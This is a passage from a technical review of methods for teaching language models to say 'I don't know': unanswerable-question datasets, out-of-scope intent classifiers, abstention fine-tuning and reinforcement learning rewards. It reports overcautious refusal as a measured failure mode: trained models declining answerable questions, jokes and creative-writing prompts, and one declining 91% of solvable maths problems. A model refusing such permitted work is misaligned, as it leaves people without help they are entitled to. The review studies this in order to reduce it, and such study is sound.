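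On ACE-whQA, a test set from a different source, the SCENE model averaged 73.1, compared with 62.3 for the model trained on the human-written questions. So the human-written unanswerable questions were the best training data only when the test questions were produced the same way.

Fu and colleagues also tried skipping the self-labeling and calling every edited question unanswerable. The average on SQuAD 2.0 fell only slightly, to 70.5, but the score on the answerable questions of ACE-whQA fell from 61.7 to 27.5 because the model abstained far too often. In another variant, they kept the self-labeling but dropped the edited questions that still had answers, which lowered the score on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions from 62.2 to 59.0. They suggest that if every edited question is unanswerable, a model can learn to detect edits instead of missing answers. Such a small drop is weak evidence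 for this, but including some edited questions that still have answers is an easy precaution.

### Invented names and deleted facts

All of these methods rely on a passage. For models that answer from memory, Liu and colleagues used invented names in a test collection called UnknownBench. They took the names from an online generator and put them into 10 to 15 question templates per category, producing questions like "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" A control group of 2,072 questions uses the same templates with real names, so only the name can indicate whether a question is answerable.

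Liu and colleagues made another 2,173 unanswerable questions from real search queries by replacing one randomly chosen noun with an invented word. "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" (the answer is tobiko, a kind of fish roe) became "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?" Replacing a random noun doesn't always make a question unanswerable. If the program replaced "city" in "What is the capital city of France?", most people could still answer. The researchers checked by hand whether the questions had answers.

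Researchers can make a question unanswerable by deleting the fact that answers it. This creates a real gap in the knowledge base, whereas a question about an invented library branch has a false premise if the library's desk has a complete list of branches. Deletion also leaves the question unchanged, so its wording can't reveal whether it is answerable. Patidar and colleagues deleted facts from a knowledge graph, and other researchers remove a necessary number from a mathematics problem. Every statement that supplies the answer has to be removed. If the Saturday hours are deleted from one part of a library's web page but remain in the footer, or the page says elsewhere that "we close at four all weekend", the question still has an answer. A language model may also remember the hours from its training. Whether it should then abstain depends on whether the developers want it to answer only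 from the page.

### Real questions that found no answer

Some datasets use questions from people who didn't know whether an answer existed. For NewsQA, workers wrote questions about a news article after seeing only a summary of it. Only 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the full article, so this is a slow way to collect unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of those were mislabeled and that others asked for things like a summary. Natural Questions was built in a similar way, by starting with real search queries and looking for a passage afterwards.

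In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) distinguish "information-seeking" unanswerable questions from "adversarial" ones, which people write to resemble answerable questions. They trained three models on SQuAD 2.0, which contains adversarial questions. The models' F1 averaged 76.1 on new adversarial questions but only 47.3 on information-seeking ones.

This is a problem for the library, because readers who ask about Sunday hours aren't trying to trick anyone. A model trained on carefully written look-alike questions may do worse when the page simply doesn't mention Sundays. Tran and Kretchmar raised the information-seeking score to 65.7 by changing how training treats unanswerable questions and by giving some answerable questions a second, artificial answer, but the score on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions fell from 83.3 to 78.4.

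### Classifiers that turn requests away

Before trying to answer a request, some systems use a classifier to match it to a supported function, such as renewing a loan or finding a branch. The classifier must also be able to reject requests that fit none of these functions.

The usual test is CLINC150, a dataset by Larson and colleagues. It has 150 queries for each of 150 functions and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by accident when they were supposed to write queries for a supported function. The rest came from prompts based on topics from sites like Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four queries per prompt to keep them varied. Larson and colleagues reserved 1,000 of the out-of-scope queries for testing, which left few for training.

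They compared three methods. The first adds a "none of these" class and trains it on out-of-scope examples. The second has no such class and rejects a request if the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold. The third uses one classifier to decide whether the request is in scope and another to pick the function. These are the results for BERT, the language model that was best at recognizing supported functions:

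| Method | Accuracy on supported requests | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two classifiers, 250 out-of-scope examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The threshold did better than the extra class with 100 examples, but worse with 250. The extra class probably needs more examples because "none of these" has no subject of its own. A library desk's classifier trained on restaurant bookings and taxi orders in this class may not recognize that a request for medical advice also belongs there. A threshold needs out-of-scope examples only to set the cutoff, but it fails if the classifier is overconfident about unfamiliar requests.

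### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier to be unsure. Alongside its normal training data, it sees a large collection of unrelated text, the outliers, and learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it reads them. Training minimizes

average of [−log f_y(x)] + λ × average of [H(U; f(x′))].

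The first average is over normal examples x, and f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. The second is over outliers x′. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k, and H is the cross-entropy:

H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) × [log f_1(x′) + … + log f_k(x′)].

The weight λ was 1 in the text experiments. Suppose the library desk has four functions and receives an encyclopedia sentence about volcanoes. If the desk gives each function a probability of 0.25, the second term is 1.39, its lowest possible value. If it gives one function 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the term is 3.46, so training pushes the desk away from that confident guess. After training, the desk rejects requests with a threshold as before.

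Hendrycks and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers for three text classifiers, then tested the classifiers on other kinds of unfamiliar text. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 0.82 to 0.99 for one that sorted questions by type, and from 0.62 to 0.89 for one that judged movie reviews.

The choice of outliers matters a lot. When the researchers made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They had to process text outliers to look more like the normal data, because otherwise the network could find easy cues. In CLINC150, for example, queries are all in lower case without final punctuation, so a classifier could recognize unprocessed Wikipedia sentences by their capitals and periods. When Larson and colleagues added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to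 the out-of-scope training data for the first of their two classifiers, the BERT version caught only 40.4% of out-of-scope requests.

### Near misses and plainly foreign requests

A model for a library desk may get requests that are clearly unrelated to its work, such as "Order me a pizza", and near misses such as "Renew my passport", which sounds like a request to renew a book. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tests both kinds and finds near misses substantially harder to detect, as *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) had already found for older models. Developers can easily make near misses by leaving some functions out of training. For example, they could train the library model without any requests to reserve a book, then treat those requests as out of scope.

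Language models can also write unanswerable questions that resemble answerable ones. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li et al., 2024) describes giving ChatGPT two words that were common in requests for a supported function and asking for a question that used both but was about something else. For a library, "renew" and "card" might produce "How do I renew my gym card?" Classifiers had more trouble with these questions than with ordinary out-of-scope queries. Training on some of the generated questions improved performance on both kinds. The improvement on ordinary queries is more convincing, because a classifier could do well on the generated ones by learning patterns in ChatGPT's writing.

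More recent methods don't require anyone to write new requests. *DROID* (2025) uses both unrelated sentences and artificial outliers, which exist only as points in the model's internal representation of text. The artificial outliers are easy to produce, but nobody can read them to check that they are out of scope.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) changes the list of functions instead. A small classifier proposes three functions, and a language model picks one or decides that none fits. Each training request appears twice, once with the classifier's proposals and the correct label, and once with three wrong functions chosen at random and the label "out of scope". The same request has both labels, so its wording alone can't reveal which is correct. But the model might learn to recognize lists of unrelated functions, because randomly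 chosen functions usually have nothing to do with the request. For a real out-of-scope request that resembles a supported one, the classifier would propose three functions that sound right.

Current language models can detect out-of-scope queries without any out-of-scope training examples. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a team of AI agents read the unlabeled CLINC150 test queries and wrote descriptions of the categories they found. GPT-5-mini then used these descriptions to assign each query to a category or mark it "out of scope". It correctly marked 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and wrongly marked 96 of the 4,500 in-scope queries, about 2%.

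Most of the remaining errors were about the limits of a function. The classifier filed a question about a credit card's cashback rate under checking a rewards balance. It rejected "how can i unfreeze my bank account" because the description covered only questions about why an account was frozen. In another run, the agents created new categories, such as general knowledge, from some of the out-of-scope queries, and 711 of the 1,000 ended up in supported categories. A library that already knows its desk's functions wouldn't have the problem of new categories, but it would still have to describe those functions carefully.

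### Wrong labels and the cost of checking

Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent mistakes on CLINC150 were errors in the dataset. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled "out of scope", although weather is one of the 150 functions. Three requests about a lost school report card are labeled as reports of a lost bank card.

A wrong label does more damage in training than in testing. Rajpurkar and colleagues read a sample of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 7% had answers. If the same rate holds in the training set, about 3,000 of its 43,498 unanswerable questions are mislabeled, and training on them encourages a model to abstain from questions it could answer.

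Editing an answerable question can easily produce another question that has an answer. Suppose a developer takes "Which branch opened in 1962 and lends telescopes?" and changes the year to 1963. The new question is unanswerable only if no telescope-lending branch opened in 1963, so the developer has to check when each of those branches opened.

Checking takes more work when the knowledge base is larger. A checker has to read one paragraph for SQuAD 2.0, but has to know all 150 functions for CLINC150. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own sentences, first against the function it was supposed to avoid and then against the whole list. It made some mistakes, so the researchers also checked the results by hand.

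Checking that a question has no answer is hardest when a system can search the whole web. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested AI agents that search repeatedly and write a report. To see whether the agents would reject an impossible task, they took 25 difficult answerable questions and changed one detail in each, such as a date, a quantity or a logical relationship, so that no answer met all the conditions. They spent about 30 minutes checking each question, or about 12 hours in total. At that rate, checking all of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions would take almost 27,000 hours. Even a careful search can't rule out an answer somewhere on the web. For questions about a person's identity, for example, the researchers had to establish that nobody in the world fit the description.

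## How are language models fine-tuned to say "I don't know"?

When a language model answers from memory, its own mistakes can supply the training examples. Developers don't have to invent a name or edit a passage. They can take ordinary questions with known answers, find the ones this particular model gets wrong, and train it to decline them. *R-Tuning* does this in three steps:

1. Sort the training questions into "certain" and "uncertain" sets, according to whether the model answers them correctly.
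2. Write a target response for each question. In the simplest version, the target is the correct answer for a certain question and "I don't know" for an uncertain one.
3. Fine-tune the model on both sets.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses this simple version and another that adds retrieved passages to the question. The main version in *R-Tuning* keeps the correct answer in every target, then adds a question about whether the model answered accurately from its own knowledge, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The trained model always gives an answer, and developers can decide later which answers to withhold.

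The researchers tested this version on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on many subjects. They ranked a model's answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. LLaMA-13B, an open model, scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the scores were almost equal, at 94.4 and 94.0. The paper also reports gains on a task not seen in training.

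### Ten answers to one question

A single answer can't show how reliably a model knows something. Other methods sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count the correct ones. Suppose the library's help desk is a language model answering from memory, and its developers ask it ten times what year the Harbor Street branch opened. It answers 1962, which is correct, six times, 1963 three times and 1971 once.

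Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, set the cut-off at 0.1, so a model "knows" an answer if at least one try in ten is correct. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set it at 1.0, so all ten must be correct. The same ten answers therefore lead to different training examples:

| Method | Label | Target response |
|---|---|---|
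| *R-Tuning* | Certain, if the one answer it checks is 1962 | "1962", then "I am sure" |
| Yang and colleagues, basic version | Known | "1962" |
| Yang and colleagues, with confidence | Known | "1962", after a statement of about 60% confidence |
| Yang and colleagues, one target per try | Known six times, unknown four times | Six targets of "1962" and four apologies |
| Cheng and colleagues | Unknown | A statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge |

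This question counts as known at any cut-off up to 0.6 and as unknown at any higher one. The choice of cut-off depends on how cautious the model should be. Under the threshold rule for abstaining, a cut-off of c suits a penalty of L = c/(1 − c) for a wrong answer. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore makes sense if a wrong answer does about a ninth as much harm as a right one does good, and no finite penalty justifies a cut-off of 1.0.

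A variant called R-Tuning-U doesn't need the correct answers to sort the questions. It measures how much the ten answers disagree, using their entropy:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of tries that gave answer a. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, u is 0.90. If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0. The method labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "uncertain", so the label for the Harbor Street question also depends on which other questions are in the set.

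### What the trained models do

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. In their results, "missed questions" are those that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model still didn't answer correctly. The next column gives the false abstention rate among questions that the original model answered correctly.

| Training | Missed questions declined | Correctly answered questions now declined | Accuracy |
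|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| None, but the prompt allows declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Basic version | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One target per try | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The basic version did better than the prompt on every measure. The model trained with one target per try declined the most questions that the original had got wrong, but it also had the highest false abstention rate. Out of every 100 questions, it declined about 12 that the original had answered correctly and at most 18 that the original had got wrong. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. On a second dataset, built from real search queries, the model's false abstention rate rose to 24%.

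Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with their strict cut-off made a smaller Llama 2 model decline to answer too often. They reduced the problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They first fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, then built the pairs from its responses to the other half. They treated a correct answer as preferable to "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" as preferable to the model's wrong answer for unknown ones.

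This probably helps because ordinary fine-tuning never shows the model that "I don't know" is a bad response to a question it can answer. The trained models answered correctly or appropriately declined on up to 79% of the test questions. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to produce the refusal sentence accurately, so the researchers combined it with some ordinary fine-tuning.

They also trained the model on the combined datasets from different cut-offs, with each example's caution level stated in the prompt. A developer can then make the model more or less cautious by changing that level, without retraining it.

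### A token for not knowing

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token, IDK, to the vocabulary of existing models. They then continued pretraining on ordinary text, with no questions or labels. Normally, the training target gives a probability of 1 to the token that actually comes next. Their method moves some of that probability to IDK whenever the model's top prediction is wrong:

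target = (1 − λ) × y + λ × 1_IDK

λ = Π × [1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token)].

Here y puts all the probability on the correct token, 1_IDK puts it all on IDK, and Π limits how much can move from the correct token to IDK. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. With Π at 1/2, λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for IDK. With this Π, the correct token's share never falls below one half, so the target never gives IDK a higher probability than the right answer.

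If "France" is already the most likely token, λ is 0. Training then adds a penalty of −log(1 − p(IDK)) to discourage unnecessary use of IDK.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on about a billion tokens this way. On TriviaQA, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 52.0% to 72.5%, and it still answered 52.0% of all questions correctly. On PopQA, which has more obscure questions, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by more than two-fifths, from 35.5% to 20.5%. These figures imply that it attempted about 72% of the TriviaQA questions and only 26% of the PopQA ones.

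Abstaining below a probability threshold, which requires no extra training, lost about as many correct PopQA answers as the training method did, but only 64.6% of the remaining answers were right. The training method didn't work for the two smallest models tested, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters and almost stopped giving correct answers.

SEAL, a method by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, uses the same formula, with a token called REJ and the same limit of one half. It applies the formula during fine-tuning on questions and answers, and the model never outputs REJ. The program writing the response instead compares several candidates and chooses the one with the highest value of

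log p(response) − average of [−log(1 − p(REJ))].

The average is over the tokens in the response. A token adds 0.11 to the average if the model gives REJ a probability of 0.1 there, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. This steers the model toward statements it is more sure of. In this form, SEAL makes the model's answers more accurate but doesn't make it decline questions, although the paper also describes an extension that does.

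These methods rest on different assumptions about where a model's knowledge ends. R-Tuning and the methods of Yang and Cheng treat a correct answer as evidence of knowledge, while R-Tuning-U uses the consistency of the model's answers. The IDK token and SEAL treat a badly predicted token as evidence of ignorance, which is doubtful in ordinary text because several words may fit. After "The Harbor Street branch is", the next word could be "small", "open" or "near". A model could have learned everything about the branch and still predict a different word from the one in the text.

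### How "known" and "unknown" labels go wrong

Ten tries are a small sample. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, its chance of getting ten out of ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, so a cut-off of 1.0 is more likely to label the question "unknown" than "known". With a cut-off of 0.1, one correct answer in ten is enough for "known", and a model that is right only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of getting at least one.

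Lucky guesses are especially common in multiple-choice tests. A model guessing at random among four choices has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. R-Tuning checks only one answer per question, but a quarter of such guesses would still end up in its "certain" set. Its smallest model had an average precision of about 25% on MMLU, the level expected from guessing, so many of that model's "certain" labels probably came from lucky guesses.

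The program that checks the answers can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, a method that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. With a cut-off of 1.0, failing to recognize one correct answer out of ten is enough to change the label.

Rewording the question tests knowledge better, but it can introduce new errors. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recall Rewrite, a method that labels each factual claim in a training response separately. A second model writes five questions about the claim, and the model to be trained answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

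One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The year was the new information, and nine of the ten answers gave it correctly. But all five questions also asked for the city, and three answers named the wrong one, so the method labeled the claim unknown. Of the 8,199 claims it labeled unknown, 19% had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers clearly supported them.

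A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. When the researchers asked about a lyric that their data attributes to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", all ten answers named "Beautiful Day" by U2. Recall Rewrite correctly labeled the claim unknown. R-Tuning-U would have put the question in the certain set because the ten answers matched.

Most of these methods label the questions before training, and training then changes the model, so even a correct label can become wrong. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 easy questions that their original model answered perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers to the 8,000 TriviaQA questions, the model got only 87.7% of the easy ones right. About a quarter of the training answers were ones the model could hardly have known. The versions trained to decline such questions still got at least 95.9% of the easy ones right.

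The main version of R-Tuning can teach a model to say "I am unsure" about facts it now knows, because the training data includes the correct answers to uncertain questions and the model may memorize them. The IDK token and SEAL avoid outdated labels by calculating λ from the model's current predictions at every training step.

### Why unfamiliar facts encourage invention

A model trained to state facts it can't recall may learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one. Becker and colleagues credit Gekhman and colleagues (2024) with showing this effect for short questions and answers, and also cite another explanation, by Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in which the new facts interfere with facts the model already knows.

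Huang and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects factual accuracy by having Llama-3-8B write biographies. Wikipedia supported 33% of the model's claims before fine-tuning, 25% after ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts, and 28% after ordinary fine-tuning on only the familiar ones. Unfamiliar facts therefore seem to explain only part of the decline. Fine-tuning with SEAL on the full mixture resulted in 30%.

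Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained three copies on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. Only the share of known facts in the ordinary responses differed. They then asked each copy for biographies of 500 people:

| Known facts in training responses | Biographies declined | Supported claims in the others |
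|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three copies trained on the same number of refusals, but unfamiliar facts almost canceled the refusals' effect. The training responses in the 0% version were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5. The researchers ran this test on only one model. Still, the difference is so large that developers probably can't teach abstention just by adding refusals to a dataset full of facts the model doesn't know.

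Removing unfamiliar facts from the training data isn't enough to teach a model to say "I don't know." An existing method that only filters out low-confidence claims produced a model that declined to write 3 of 500 biographies. Recall Rewrite, which removes unknown claims and turns a response into a refusal if too little remains, produced a model that declined 252. When the researchers cut the refusals in its training data from 302 to 100, the model declined only 66.

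### The price in false abstentions

Becker and colleagues also tested their models on UnknownBench, a collection by Liu and colleagues that includes questions with invented names. They used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. On all three parts of the test, Recall Rewrite declined more of the unanswerable questions than any other method, but it also had the lowest precision, which is the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (first figure) with Recall Rewrite (second). The precision and the share of unanswerable questions declined come from the paper, and the share of answerable questions declined is calculated from them.

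| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% | 83% → 74% |
| Invented name | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% | 79% → 71% |
| Real search query with an invented word | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% | 68% → 63% |

On the altered search queries, the method caught 28 more unanswerable questions per 100 but also declined 23 more answerable ones. Its F1 scores were still the highest, because F1 rises when more unanswerable questions are caught.

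Some of these refusals may be appropriate, because UnknownBench, like SelfAware, labels a question answerable even if a small model doesn't know the answer. The biographies are a better check, because the researchers could compare each refusal with what the ordinarily fine-tuned model wrote. That model answered 248 of the 252 prompts that the Recall Rewrite model declined. In 224 of those answers, fewer than 40% of the claims were true, and only one biography was mostly correct.

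Recall Rewrite did worse on WildHalu, a test that covers a broader range of subjects. It declined 55 of 500 prompts, including 8 that the ordinary model had answered mostly correctly. In one of those 8 answers, about the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were true.

Other false abstentions came from errors in the training data. The model that rewrote the responses sometimes replaced a good one with a refusal, even when there were no unknown claims to remove. It also replaced responses to prompts like "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. The trained model declined 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Filtering out such refusals before training would probably prevent many of these false abstentions without making the model less likely to say "I don't know" when it should.

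In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which changes to a training set affect abstention most. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. From 64,000 examples, they selected the 1,600 that should encourage abstention most and the 1,600 that should discourage it most. They then retrained four small open models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses.

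Deleting the examples that discourage abstention, or doubling the weight of those that encourage it, did not reliably increase abstention as expected, and some changes reduced it. Replacing the responses in the discouraging examples with statements like "I cannot provide a reliable answer" worked much better. It also worked better than replacing the responses in 1,600 random examples. Deletion may be weak because it leaves tens of thousands of answered prompts and adds no examples of abstaining.

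These are the results before and after replacing the responses in the discouraging examples. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and accuracy is the share of its decisions to answer or abstain that were correct.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% → 49% | 66% → 62% | 64% → 63% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% → 63% | 75% → 64% | 69% → 69% |
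| Gemma3-4B | 42% → 49% | 73% → 72% | 67% → 68% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% → 63% | 77% → 68% | 70% → 70% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the models must have gained roughly as many false abstentions as correct ones, although Luo and colleagues call the increase in false abstentions minor. The added abstentions are a clear benefit only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than giving a right one.

The study also provides little evidence about whether a model can recognize gaps in its own knowledge. The researchers replaced responses without checking whether the model knew the answer, and they chose the examples using mostly questions that nobody can answer or that have false premises. The gains were largest on those kinds of questions. On questions that lacked necessary context, replacing the selected responses often worked worse than replacing random ones.

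## What does reinforcement learning do to abstention?

Fine-tuning gives a model responses to copy, whereas reinforcement learning rewards responses the model writes itself. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. Accuracy tests have the same flaw, but in reinforcement learning the score directly changes the model's behavior.

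### Eight replies to one question

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model replies to each question several times, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each reply:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Reinforcement learning makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a library's help-desk model is asked eight times what year the Harbor Street branch opened. It gives one right answer and five wrong ones, and says "I don't know" twice. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. If a wrong answer instead earns −1, the average is −0.5.

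| Reply | Reward minus average (1 or 0) | Advantage | Reward minus average (1, 0 or −1) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | +0.875 | +2.65 | +1.5 | +2.12 |
| Wrong (5) | −0.125 | −0.38 | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" (2) | −0.125 | −0.38 | +0.5 | +0.71 |

The first reward gives 0 to both abstentions and wrong answers, so training discourages them equally. If none of the eight replies is right, they all earn 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. This reward can therefore reduce abstention but never increase it.

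With the second reward, an abstention scores above the group average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The model should therefore learn to abstain when its answer is less than 50% likely to be right, which is the threshold rule with a penalty of L = 1.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward in *TruthRL*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Abstention quickly fell to almost zero with the two-valued reward, while the model trained with the three-valued reward kept abstaining on some questions.

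### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied this loss in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics using the ordinary reward for right answers, then tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. In some cases, the training reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in relative terms, though the models had declined at most about 20% of the questions on average before training. On one set of mathematical word problems, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

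To counter the effect, the researchers needed unanswerable problems that looked solvable. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems. The model could delete a necessary condition, make one vague, add an unrealistic one, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". The model chose the type of edit and could leave a problem unchanged, because a clumsy edit, such as a clock showing 25:15, would be too easy to spot.

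Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 problems and judged 87% of o3-mini's edits valid, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Their agreement was only moderate, even after they had discussed their disagreements. Proving that a competition problem has no solution can take a lot of mathematics.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with edited problems in place of 10% of the originals. A right answer to an ordinary problem earned 1, as did "I don't know" in response to an edited one. Everything else earned 0. These are the results of ordinary training (first figure) and of training with the edited problems (second):

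| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | SelfAware questions declined | Grade-school problems solved | AMC 2023 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

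The method worked well for the three larger models. The smallest one needed a training set with 30% edited problems to decline most unanswerable questions. Accuracy usually fell by five percentage points or less, but the drop reached ten points on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. When edited problems made up half of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

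The SelfAware results are the most surprising, because the training contained only mathematics and SelfAware's questions are factual or philosophical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, which seems too strong. They tested only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%, and one of theirs scored 99%. They didn't measure how many answerable factual questions the models declined after training. Nobody can answer SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so declining them is also little evidence that a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge.

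The reward gives a model no reason to admit such gaps either. Suppose a problem has probability u of being defective, and the model has probability p of solving it if it is sound. Declining earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p. If a problem is clearly sound but far too hard for the model, u is close to 0, and a wild guess earns more on average than declining. The training therefore teaches a model to spot defective problems. Ren and colleagues found that a model can be much better at this than at recognizing its own gaps.

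### A neutral reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues' three-valued reward doesn't depend on whether a question has an answer. It is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining can also pay off on ordinary questions that the model can't answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents in the prompt:

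| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| A version of R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers. TruthRL produced 3.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but also about 20 fewer wrong ones. TruthRL's result is better overall if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

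Without documents, the same model's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, averaged over four datasets, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The method did less well on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Both models Wei and colleagues trained gave more wrong answers than right ones on that dataset, with or without documents, so always abstaining would have scored higher. Without documents, Llama gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

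TruthRL also did better than fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics. The R-Tuning model declined 91% of the problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Wei and colleagues tried other rewards for abstaining. A reward of r makes abstention worthwhile when the chance of being right is below (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25% and 75%. The model abstained on 15% of questions with the lower reward, 24% with the neutral one and 34% with the higher one. The neutral reward gave the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones, but that score counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half as much as a right answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with the neutral reward 49.2.

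Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions that the model had got wrong in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which become outdated during training. The simple reward avoids this problem by comparing each abstention with the model's current answers to the same question.

*TIAR* (2026) criticizes the three-valued reward for using a 50% threshold on every question, regardless of difficulty. It instead makes the reward for abstaining depend on the model's success rate p on the question. The reward is 1 when p is 0, 0 when p is 0.5, and −1 when p is 1, values that fit the formula 1 − 2p. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better only when p is below 50%. The change does strengthen the training signal on very easy and very hard questions.

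### Rewards for calibrated confidence

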